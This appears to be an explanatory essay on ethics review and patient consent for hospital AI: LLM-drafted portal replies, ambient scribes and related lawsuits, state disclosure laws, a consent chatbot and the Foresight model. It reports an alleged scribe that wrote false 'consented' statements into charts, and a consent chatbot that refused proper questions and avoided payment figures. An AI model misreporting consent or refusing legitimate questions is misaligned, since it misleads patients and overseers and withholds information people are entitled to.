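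*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians edit nearly all the drafts they use. They also leave most drafts unused. Stanford's clinicians used 20 percent of their drafts on average, but that average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Together, they used about one in seven of all the drafts offered.

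### Who counted as a participant

Stanford ran its pilot for five weeks in July and August 2023. The university's IRB office determined that the study was quality improvement and did not need the consent that a board would require. The organizers emailed the clinicians, who could opt out. The methods section mentions no notice to patients, although the system sent their messages and clinic notes to the model.

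The measurements were about clinicians too. Garcia and colleagues counted how often 162 of them used the drafts, timed their work from the system's logs, and surveyed them about workload and exhaustion. The clinicians did not spend less time on messages, but the 73 who completed both surveys felt less burdened. The article concludes that there were "no adverse safety signals", which is weak reassurance because none of its listed outcomes measures harm to patients.

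UC San Diego used a more elaborate study design and told patients more. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that recruited 52 physicians in summer 2023 and randomly assigned 25 to get the drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians who had not volunteered served as a comparison group. A university committee that distinguishes quality improvement from research decided the study was not research with human participants, so it did not go to the review board. The physicians gave implied consent by answering a survey.

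By default, replies to patients ended with a line stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. Patients saw this notice too late to keep their message from the model. In one published example, the notice already appears in the raw draft, before any doctor had reviewed that draft. Hospitals have no common guideline on such notices.

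The physicians with drafts spent about 22 percent longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 18 percent longer. Time spent writing did not clearly change. The team had designed the study to detect a 20 percent time saving. Nobody measured whether patients understood the longer replies or acted on them.

NYU Langone, a health system in New York, started with a silent test in which GPT-4 drafted replies that no clinician saw. For *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues gave 16 primary care doctors a mix of these drafts and replies that staff had sent, without identifying which were which. The doctors rated the information about equally good and preferred the model's communication style, but they hardly agreed with one another. The drafts were also harder to read, requiring about an eighth-grade reading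 level, compared with between sixth and seventh grade for the staff's replies.

The NYU study met the university's own criteria for quality improvement and did not go to a review board. The 16 raters consented by accepting the survey, but the methods section does not mention notifying the patients whose messages they read. This was still the safest of the three designs, since the drafts could not influence anyone's care. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) also used the quality improvement label, for a live pilot in Colorado. Hu and colleagues report that staff there used 12 percent of 21,323 drafts.

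In all three pilots described at length, the participants were clinicians, who had some choice about taking part, while the patients had no choice, although a bad reply would hurt them and not the clinician. The hospitals broke no obvious rule by leaving the patients out, but they classified the drafts as a tool for staff and therefore evaluated them as one.

UC San Diego used a stricter process for a later project, an assistant that explains test results directly to patients. The review board approved the study and patients gave electronic informed consent, according to *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026). The stricter process makes sense because no clinician reads the assistant's answer before the patient does. The university tested the assistant in summer 2025, in a copy of the portal that was not in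 everyday use. Of the 211 people who consented, 131 completed a usability survey, and most said they would use the assistant again.

The research team checked the assistant's answers for accuracy only at the start, and did not log them or systematically review them for errors or unsafe advice. The board's involvement secured the patients' consent, but it did not lead anyone to find out how often the assistant was wrong.

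### What an unedited draft could do

The best-known estimate of harm comes from a 2023 simulation in Boston, reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients with questions about symptoms, and an oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were willing to send them.

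The oncologists gave 156 ratings of the drafts. In 11 ratings (7.1 percent), they judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6 percent), a risk of death. The problem was usually that the draft failed to recognize or convey urgency, rather than that it made a medical error. These percentages reflect doctors' opinions about invented patients, and the figure for death comes from one doctor's rating, so they don't measure how often such drafts injure patients.

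The editing results are more troubling for hospitals that rely on a clinician to catch mistakes. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors wrote unaided. The doctors' own replies often told the patient to come in, or said what the doctor would do next, and the drafts did this less often. So the doctors may have been adopting the model's judgment of the case along with its wording. However, they were answering invented patients, and might have edited more aggressively for real ones.

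The review board of the Dana-Farber/Harvard Cancer Center approved this study, which included no patients. The live pilots at Stanford and UC San Diego sent AI-drafted replies to thousands of patients without a review board's approval. Unlike those hospitals, the Boston team was openly doing research, with the oncologists as its subjects.

Newer models write better drafts than the 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages on a five-point scale without knowing the source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while the hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team did not measure patient outcomes or claim to have established safety. A hospital's patients also get drafts from whichever model its vendor has installed,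 which may be well behind the best available.

A Stanford paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), describes an automated checker for errors in drafts produced in real use between October 2024 and January 2025. To test the checker, a physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found at least one error in 57. That overstates the usual rate, because the team chose half of the sample from drafts that an automated check had already flagged. Some of the errors were breaches of a clinic's own routines rather than medical mistakes.

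The team then ran the checker on 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded, which suggests that clinicians reject many bad drafts. Obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or data, were rarer in the used drafts, but missed escalations, where a draft fails to send a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in them.

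That last pattern would be worrying if real, because a busy reader notices a wrong name more easily than a missing warning, but the evidence for it is thin. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, which contained 36 flagged errors, so a difference of about one percentage point amounts to one or two drafts. The checker also examined the drafts, not the final replies, so clinicians may have added the missing warnings before sending.

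Researchers have mostly continued to measure workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 staff at NYU over about ten months. Staff used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and turnaround was nearly 7 percent faster, but 80 percent of messages got no reply, and the model drafted answers to those too. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarizes a study that found clinicians replied faster but worked no less after hours.

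Editing takes up some of the time saved. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth team compared models' drafts with doctors' replies in 146,000 real conversations and found that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In a study that Cheng (2026) summarizes in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message. These edits also matter most to a patient's safety, so a hospital that judges the tool by minutes saved has an incentive to discourage them.

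### How a project earns the label

Hospitals usually use a checklist to distinguish quality improvement from research. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, the project's leader fills out a self-certification tool and, if the answers indicate quality improvement, gets a record that no application to the board is necessary. At other institutions, an IRB office or a separate committee reads the answers. Among the three pilots, the IRB office made the decision at Stanford and a specialist committee made it at UC San Diego, while Small and colleagues do not identify who applied NYU's criteria.

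Most questions on such lists are about intent, such as whether the team wants to fix a process in its own hospital or answer a question for medicine in general, whether local managers will act on the result, and whether the team would do the project even if it could never publish. Other common questions are whether the practice is already accepted elsewhere, whether patients face added risk, and whether the team will assign people at random, which many treat as a sign of research.

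OHRP, the federal oversight office, advises in its *Quality Improvement Activities FAQs* that an intention to publish is not enough to make a project research, since people publish accounts of non-research work for many reasons. This is sensible, because a hospital that reduces its infections should be able to tell others how, and treating every published improvement as research would mainly discourage hospitals from publishing.

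Under the same guidance, a quality improvement project may also be research that needs review if it introduces an untested clinical intervention and collects information on patients' outcomes to establish scientifically how well the intervention works. Garcia and colleagues write that the drafting tool "has not been assessed in clinical practice", so their pilot meets the first condition if drafting a doctor's advice counts as a clinical intervention. The portal pilots do not meet the second condition because they collected data on clinicians' clicks, time and mood instead of patients' outcomes. A hospital that tracked whether the replies harmed patients would have had a weaker case for treating its pilot only as quality improvement.

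The hospitals can reasonably argue that their projects were local in scope. Each had to decide whether to adopt a product that its record vendor was offering, and its own staff's experience was the most useful evidence. But Tai-Seale and colleagues open their article by calling for timely tests of AI in medicine, and they chose a randomized design with a control group because it would give more trustworthy findings. A project can aim both to inform a local decision and to add to medical knowledge. If a checklist has room only for the main aim, a team can answer truthfully and still leave out the other.

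### The Michigan checklist

The best-known dispute over this boundary was about a much simpler tool, a checklist. In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began using a program designed by Peter Pronovost, a physician at Johns Hopkins, to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. Staff were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that were no longer needed. The checklist helped them follow these steps, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one.

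*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) reported data from 103 units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The Common Rule applied because a federal agency had funded the study, and the Johns Hopkins review board had classed it as exempt.

After a complaint, OHRP concluded in 2007 that the board had been wrong. It found that the project was research on human subjects because the team was systematically testing whether the program worked, and that a board should have reviewed it and dealt with consent. Data collection stopped. In the New York Times article *A Lifesaving Checklist* (2007), the surgeon Atul Gawande argued that the regulators were putting patients at risk to protect them from a list of hygiene measures.

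OHRP closed the case in February 2008, announcing that hospitals could go on using the checklist because they were now doing so purely for clinical care. It did not retract its view that the original project had been research, but it said the project would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent and for expedited review, which one board member can do alone.

The dispute did not produce a clearer rule. In 2015 the federal agencies proposed to exclude some quality improvement from the Common Rule, but they dropped the idea from the final version in 2017. The exclusion would have applied only to efforts to spread an accepted practice. It would have covered the Michigan steps, since each was already standard advice, but not the use of an LLM to write to patients in 2023.

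### The defense of testing without a board

Hospitals change how they treat people all the time, usually without finding out whether the change helped. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes a program NYU Langone set up to find out. The hospital runs small randomized comparisons of its own routine services, such as reminders, letters and prompts to doctors, and treats them as quality improvement. It completed ten in the first year. One showed that its phone calls to patients after discharge were not reducing readmissions, so the staff making those calls could do more useful work.

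For work like this, a full board review could do more harm than good. The hospital could legally make all its calls, or none, without asking anyone. Requiring review only when it randomizes the calls gives it a reason to skip the comparison, as with the discharge-summary tool.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues have found that the public tends to make the same distinction. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, which closely resembles the Michigan project, a hospital director wants fewer catheter infections and either prints safety precautions on the back of doctors' badges or hangs them on a poster. People who read about one of these policies generally found it appropriate, but those who read that the director would randomly assign patients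 to one or the other, to learn which worked better, approved less.

The effect appeared in several fields besides medicine and among people with more education and relevant professional experience. It persisted when there was no reason to prefer either policy. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may assume that someone who imposes an untested policy knows it works. If board members react the same way, they will judge a careful comparison of two policies more harshly than the rollout of one without testing.

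Other researchers dispute how general the aversion to experiments is. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst arm. In their view, people object to an experiment because they object to how it treats some participants. Meyer's group responded with studies in which each person rated both policies and the experiment. A substantial share still rated the experiment lower than either policy. The aversion seems real in at least some cases, though its size varies with the scenario.

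The finding that people are inconsistent does not show that testing needs no outside review. A hospital could become consistent either by relaxing about experiments or by looking harder at the policies it imposes untested. For a phone call or a poster, relaxing is clearly right, because the worst likely result is that nothing improves. But a draft that treats a cancer patient's emergency as routine could do serious harm if a tired clinician sends it. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing AI directly in live record systems carries significant safety risks, and offers a separate environment where hospitals can try it first. NYU's silent phase served much the same purpose.

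The defense also assumes that the hospital will notice if the tool causes problems. In the portal pilots, the people who wanted the tool also chose what to measure, and they chose outcomes about staff. Someone with no stake in the rollout could have asked in an afternoon what would happen to a patient whose urgent message got a soothing reply, and who would check for such cases. It would have been reasonable to require a clinician outside the project to read a random sample of sent replies for missed emergencies. This would have needed no consent forms and hardly any delay.

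It is less certain that a board would have asked. The Michigan precedent suggests that it would have treated the pilots as minimal risk and waived patients' consent, and the UC San Diego board approved the 2025 assistant even though the team kept no log of its answers. The case for outside review is therefore strongest if the reviewer knows how these drafts fail. A reviewer who checked only privacy and consent forms would probably have approved the pilots unchanged.

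## AI scribes that record the visit, and what patients are asked to agree to

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to write the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Hospitals buy scribes to reduce clinicians' paperwork, much as they bought software that drafts replies to portal messages. But a scribe records the patient's voice, so a hospital must decide what to ask patients to agree to, whether or not anyone calls the project research.

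### The Sharp lawsuit

On November 26, 2025, a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, in the county's Superior Court. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) describes the complaint, which alleges that Sharp began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025 and that the app sent audio of entire visits to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. The complaint also alleges that Sharp neither told patients nor let them refuse. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

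Saucedo says he learned of the recording by reading the notes from a July appointment. According to the complaint, Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts saying they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened. The clinic allegedly apologized and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

By the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. According to Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, state law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million, though the suit does not specify an amount. Sharp responded that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities" and that it could not comment on pending litigation. Both accounts describe a proposed class action, and neither reports a ruling on the allegations.

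The claim about the charts matters beyond Sharp because other hospitals use templates to document what patients were told. Stanford's emergency department notes include a standard section recording that the patient was notified, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. A sentence from a template is weak evidence that a doctor asked the patient anything. The audio recording might settle a dispute, but a Washington judge has ruled that patients have no right to it, reasoning that such recordings resemble handwritten notes (AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*).

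Other San Diego hospitals told Sisson that they ask patients for consent. UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year, plus verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente and Rady Children's Hospital also require clinicians to ask first. Abridge tells clinicians to follow their organization's consent policy. It suggests they tell patients that a tool records the conversation to help write the note, then ask, "Is that okay with you?" The suggested wording doesn't mention AI or an outside company.

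More suits followed in 2026. In April, patients sued two other California systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over Abridge recordings, TechTarget reports. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that nobody mentioned the scribe and that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations, according to *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin).

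### Whose consent the trials sought

In a two-month trial that began in November 2024, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no AI scribe. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, found that Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. Physicians used the scribes in about three out of ten visits, or about 15,000 in all. On a questionnaire, the physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

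In the trial reported in Tundra Space's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, physicians had to tell patients about the recording and get their verbal consent, and the hospital tracked refusals. These rules appear in the trial's registration, which the paper reproduces. The registration also describes the initiative as not being done for research purposes, which is odd for a registered, randomized trial with a control group.

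A follow-up used 749 patient surveys to test whether the scribes changed how well doctors communicated. Its protocol, *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), states that UCLA's review board approved the study. But the study's entry in ISRCTN, a public trial registry, titled *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, reads "Ethics approval not required". Perhaps the board looked at the project and decided it needed no formal approval. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a board had protected these patients.

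UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, separated consent to care from consent to research more clearly. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-week trial in which 66 clinicians received the AI scribe Abridge in three waves, in random order. Patients gave verbal consent to the recording as part of routine care, while clinicians consented to the research. The hospital had bought the licenses for clinical use regardless of the trial, so the review board treated the study as minimal risk and gave it expedited review. The argument for the first Nairobi study, that research on a rollout adds little, is more persuasive here because UW Health's clinicians asked patients about the tool itself.

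UW Health also checked whether clinicians were asking for consent. In a trial with 20 clinicians, the team found gaps and revised the training and workflow. It monitored consent on a live dashboard, alongside measures of use and efficiency. However, the team redesigned the note template to fill in compliance information automatically, including the patient's consent to the scribe. If the dashboard relied on that line, it could show consent from patients who were never asked, which is the failure Saucedo alleges.

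Most early scribe studies were not randomized, and review boards usually did not classify them as human subjects research. Sutter's own board classified a 100-clinician test of Abridge as quality improvement, according to *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*. The board at UC Davis decided that a pilot there was not human subjects research, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* concludes that study-specific consent was therefore unnecessary. Yale's board reached a similar decision about a six-system study of Abridge because the researchers analyzed only de-identified survey data (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*).

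These decisions may all be correct, but they settle only whether patients had to agree to research. A hospital still needs whatever permission state law requires for the recording. The University of Chicago's pilot was exempt from any consent requirement by the review board, but *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* reports that clinicians still obtained patients' consent before recording.

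### Four kinds of agreement

Using an AI scribe involves four separate agreements, though a patient who nods when a doctor puts a phone on the desk may seem to have agreed to everything that follows. A review board directly controls only one of the four.

State law and hospital policy require doctors to get informed consent for procedures and treatments. A scribe that only transcribes and summarizes is probably neither, so the requirement is unlikely to apply. That could change if the product also advises the doctor. The law firm McDermott, in *All about AI scribes*, notes that some scribes already offer clinical prompts during the visit, and tells hospitals to check whether such features make the software a medical device.

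State law sets the minimum consent needed to record a visit, and it varies. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone's consent. New York has no law on AI scribes and generally requires the consent of only one party to a conversation, according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026), so a doctor there could usually record a visit without the patient's consent. Hospitals can require more. NYU Langone, in New York City, has its clinicians ask every patient for consent at the start of the visit.

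The review board oversees research involving AI scribes if the project counts as human subjects research. Even if the board waives consent, state recording laws still apply, because the Common Rule leaves more protective state laws in force. The board can also make lawful recording a condition of the study.

HIPAA lets a vendor handle identifiable records on the hospital's behalf, for example to write the visit note from a recording. If the contract allows, the vendor may also remove the identifiers, after which HIPAA no longer restricts use of the data, including for training future products. So whether a vendor can train on a patient's recording usually depends on the contract, which patients rarely see. A review board normally becomes involved only if the training is itself research covered by human subjects rules and uses identifiable records.

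Abridge said in 2020 that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients". Sisson found it unclear whether the company now trains on recordings from its hospital clients, and Abridge did not respond to a request for comment. The Dayton suit alleges that Abridge does train on them. Even if every clinician there had used Abridge's suggested wording and every parent had said yes, their consent would have covered only a recording that helped the doctor write a note.

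### What the disclosure laws require

Several states now require some disclosure of AI in health care, but few had scribes in mind. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that only a small number specifically require clinicians to disclose the use of a scribe. The broader laws differ in what sets them off:

| State | What the law requires | Does it reach a scribe? |
|---|---|---|
| California (AB 3030, in force since January 2025) | If generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical information, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. | Probably not, since the note is for the chart and a clinician reviews it. |
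| Texas (SB 1188, since September 2025, and HB 149, since January 2026) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell patients and review the records it creates. Providers must also disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment, normally by the day of the service. | Probably, under the broad wording of HB 149. |
| Utah (Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, amended in 2025) | Licensed professionals must disclose when a client is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one that gives medical advice. | Probably not, because the patient talks to the doctor and not to the AI. |
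| Illinois (Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, since August 2025) | Therapists who use AI with a recorded or transcribed session must explain its use and purpose in writing and get the client's consent. | Yes, in therapy. |

California's exemption for reviewed messages also covers most of the drafted portal replies described earlier, so UC San Diego's notice at the bottom of those replies went further than the later law would have required. A second California law, AB 489, forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional, but it has little bearing on recording.

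None of these laws gives a review board authority over disclosure. Paubox's *Sutter and MemorialCare face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* explains that plaintiffs in California rely on older privacy statutes because the state's AI laws barely address recording. A recorded patient's clearest legal protection in California is therefore an eavesdropping rule.

### What happens when patients are told

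Hospitals sometimes worry that disclosing the use of AI will put patients off. Researchers at Duke University tested this with AI-written messages in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). More than 1,400 members of Duke Health's patient advisory panel read replies to invented questions about a prescription refill, a drug's side effects and a possible cancer on a scan. A physician or an AI had written each reply, which was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled.

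On a five-point scale, people were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with doctors' replies. The AI's replies were longer and seemed more caring. Being told that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points, and more than three-quarters of people were satisfied whatever they were told about who wrote it. On those averages, a reply labeled as AI-written would still satisfy people more than an unlabeled one from a doctor. Disclosure therefore seems to lower satisfaction only slightly, although members of an advisory panel judging invented cases may be more relaxed about AI replies than patients waiting for real results.

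Other experiments have found that labels also affect trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they believed AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. If knowing the source would change how patients weigh advice, the source is information they care about, even though a hospital could take this finding as a reason not to disclose it.

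Patients' willingness to consent to AI scribes seems to depend more on how much detail they are given than on disclosure itself. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* studied 18 clinicians and 103 patients in NYU Langone's pilot. About 82 percent of the patients were willing to consent after a basic explanation, compared with about 55 percent after a detailed one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. On these figures, roughly a quarter of patients would agree only if told little. The sample is small and comes from one health system, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Abridge's suggested wording gives only a basic explanation.

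### Whether to ask, tell or say nothing

The first reason to ask patients for permission is that they can easily refuse. If a patient refuses a scribe, the doctor types the note, as before, and the patient loses almost nothing. In Nairobi, by contrast, it was unclear whether patients could avoid the tool at all. A UW Health clinician reported that a few patients still declined on privacy grounds after hearing how the scribe worked.

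Recording can also change what a patient is willing to say. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes concern among patients and practitioners as scribes spread into mental health care. A patient who might tell a therapist about an affair or a relapse may not want a company to keep the audio, even for a month. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent should be separate from the usual forms and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

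The argument for telling patients about a scribe without asking for their consent is that the scribe does clerical work. Doctors have long dictated notes to outside transcription services without a separate consent form, and the doctor remains responsible for what goes in the chart. Asking for consent properly also takes time. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the scribe at UW Health saved clinicians about 22 minutes of documentation a day. A doctor who spent one minute explaining the scribe to each of 20 patients would use up nearly all of that time.

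Others doubt that even notifying patients achieves much. A large hospital may use AI to sort scans, predict falls, schedule staff and check bills. A sign listing every tool, or a sentence saying the hospital uses AI, satisfies a broad disclosure rule without helping anyone make a decision. Mello, Char and Xu propose in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) that hospitals decide case by case what to tell patients, based on how much physical harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information.

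By that test, AI scribes are among the tools for which it is most worth asking patients' consent. The physical risk is fairly low, but a patient who is told about the scribe can refuse it immediately. UC San Diego's arrangement also mostly resolves the objection that asking takes too much time, since an annual form can explain storage, the vendor and any model training, leaving only a short question for each visit. Telling patients without asking their consent is easier to defend for software that sorts scans in the background, because patients have no practical way to opt out of it.

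### When a language model explains the study

Some researchers want to use language models to obtain people's consent to take part in research. A person considering a trial could ask a chatbot about the risks, the payment or the number of visits, at home and at any hour. Review boards clearly have authority over this, but their process is poorly suited to it because they approve fixed wording before a study begins, and a model writes new wording for each person.

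Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Augmenting research consent* that review boards closely examine a clinical trial's information sheet and consent form, but largely leave the consent conversation to the researcher's discretion. Nobody approves that conversation in advance, and usually nobody records it. Replacing the sheet with a chatbot therefore breaks the present rules, while using one for the conversation changes a part of consent that boards have never checked.

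Allen and colleagues accept that a model may invent facts, miss a worried expression or put pressure on people. A drug company could tune one to increase enrollment. They reply that human researchers also make mistakes and persuade people, and that a chatbot at least leaves a transcript. They recommend a hybrid in which people first meet a researcher and then choose the usual process, the chatbot or both. The model would produce a personal information sheet that includes anything the conversation missed, and a report flagging signs of confusion. The board would approve a base script and limits on the model's language, then audit a random sample of transcripts.

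The audit is the weak point, because boards are set up mainly to review documents before a study starts. It would let a board see how consent works in practice, which it can hardly do now, but a sample of transcripts read months later could come too late for someone who had joined because of a wrong answer from the chatbot. Having a researcher read each transcript before the person signs would catch more errors, though Allen and colleagues note that this would use up much of the time the chatbot saves.

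*RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) provides some of the first evidence on how such a tool performs. The system, built at Stanford around OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, answers questions about a low-risk study of cognitive training. The researchers wrote 36 questions and answers based on the study's board-approved consent form. When someone asks a question, a filter first checks whether the form contains the answer. If it does, the system finds the three most similar stored questions and the model writes a reply from their answers. Otherwise, it gives an apology and refers the person to the study team.

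They tested it with 100 questions that it should refuse and rewordings of the 36 that it should answer. For comparison, they gave the same model the whole consent form and no filter:

| System | Improper questions answered, of 100 | Proper questions refused, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 3 | 11 |
| RESPECT without its filter | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the whole form | 10 | 0 |

The filter prevented three improper answers but caused six more refusals of proper questions. RESPECT was also less accurate than the plain model. Another model compared their replies to the reworded questions with the stored answers, and scored RESPECT 0.71 and the plain model 0.90. Five members of the research team rated most of RESPECT's answers above 4 out of 5, but a reviewer noticed that, even when asked directly, it avoided giving exact payment figures, which someone deciding whether to join a study can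 reasonably expect to be told.

Giorgi and colleagues count any question about the decision itself as improper, so the system should refuse to answer a person who asks whether to take part. That protects people from being steered by software, but it also removes much of what a conversation with a researcher is for. A refusal is tolerable if a researcher is easy to reach, but much less so if the chatbot has replaced that researcher.

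No prospective participants used RESPECT, so the evaluation cannot show whether people would understand a study better or feel freer to decline it. But boards can measure the system's errors. The filter's threshold is adjustable, and Giorgi and colleagues suggest that researchers running a riskier study might accept more refusals to answer if that meant fewer improper answers. A board could set limits for both kinds of error, require a test on questions its own members wrote, and require a new test whenever the researchers changed the model.

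## Foresight: a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England

Researchers in London built Foresight to predict what would happen to patients next, and trained it on existing health records inside a locked computing environment. Unlike AI scribes and AI-drafted replies, it played no part in patients' care. England's National Health Service (NHS) paused the project three weeks after it was announced because family doctors objected to the use of their patients' records.

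### How a health record becomes training data

Foresight predicts the next medical event, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. In its *Foresight AI case study*, NHS England compares it to auto-complete for medical timelines. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight uses Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

Much of a health record consists of codes that staff enter for each diagnosis, prescription, procedure and admission. To train a model on these records, researchers usually sort each person's codes by date and turn each type of event into a token, the unit that a language model processes and predicts. They add tokens for facts such as sex, age and the time between events. An invented patient's sequence might be "male, 61, high blood pressure, blood pressure tablets, eight months, chest pain, hospital admission". Given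 the events up to the chest pain, the model assigns a probability to each possible next event. The training software then adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next event, the admission.

To make a forecast, the researchers give the trained model a patient's history and have it generate the events that follow, one at a time. If they repeat this 100 times and a heart attack appears in 8 of the continuations, the model's estimate of the risk is 8 percent.

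An earlier version of Foresight drew on doctors' written notes in records from two London hospital trusts and an American dataset. In *Foresight—a generative pretrained transformer for modelling of patient timelines* (2024), Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues report that a patient's next new disorder was among the model's ten best guesses 68 percent of the time at one trust and 76 percent at the other.

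The national version used only coded data, but from about 57 million people. The data covered more than 10 billion events (about 175 per person) of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. One of the model's lead researchers calls the data "broad but shallow" in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), an announcement from NIHR Maudsley BRC, a research center that supported the work.

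The records stayed in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can analyze data but cannot remove it. The model stays there too. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says neither could see the data or the model. A member of NHS staff checks any results before they leave the environment.

### An approval that dated from the pandemic

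In 2020 the health secretary directed NHS Digital, the agency that then ran national health data, to collect coded records from general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. The collection was for Covid-19 purposes only. It covered nearly everyone except people who had told their GP not to share their records.

NHS Digital then signed a data sharing agreement with a group of universities for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. Health Data Research UK, a charity, led the program through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. Several bodies reviewed the program over the next few years:

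| When | Who | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | An NHS research ethics committee in north-east England | The research program as a whole |
| June 2020 and July 2021 | The Profession Advisory Group, which represents GPs | The data sharing agreement |
| June 2020 to November 2022 | NHS Digital's independent advisory group on releasing data | The agreement, at several meetings |
| About 2023 | The program's own Approvals and Oversight Board | Foresight itself |
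| February 2024 | NHS England's Advisory Group for Data | News of an amendment to the agreement |

Only the fourth of these bodies is known to have considered the model. The GPs' group last gave advice two years before Meta released Llama 2. Papers from the program cite the ethics committee's approval to use the whole population's de-identified records without consent. It is unclear whether anyone went back to the committee about training a generative model.

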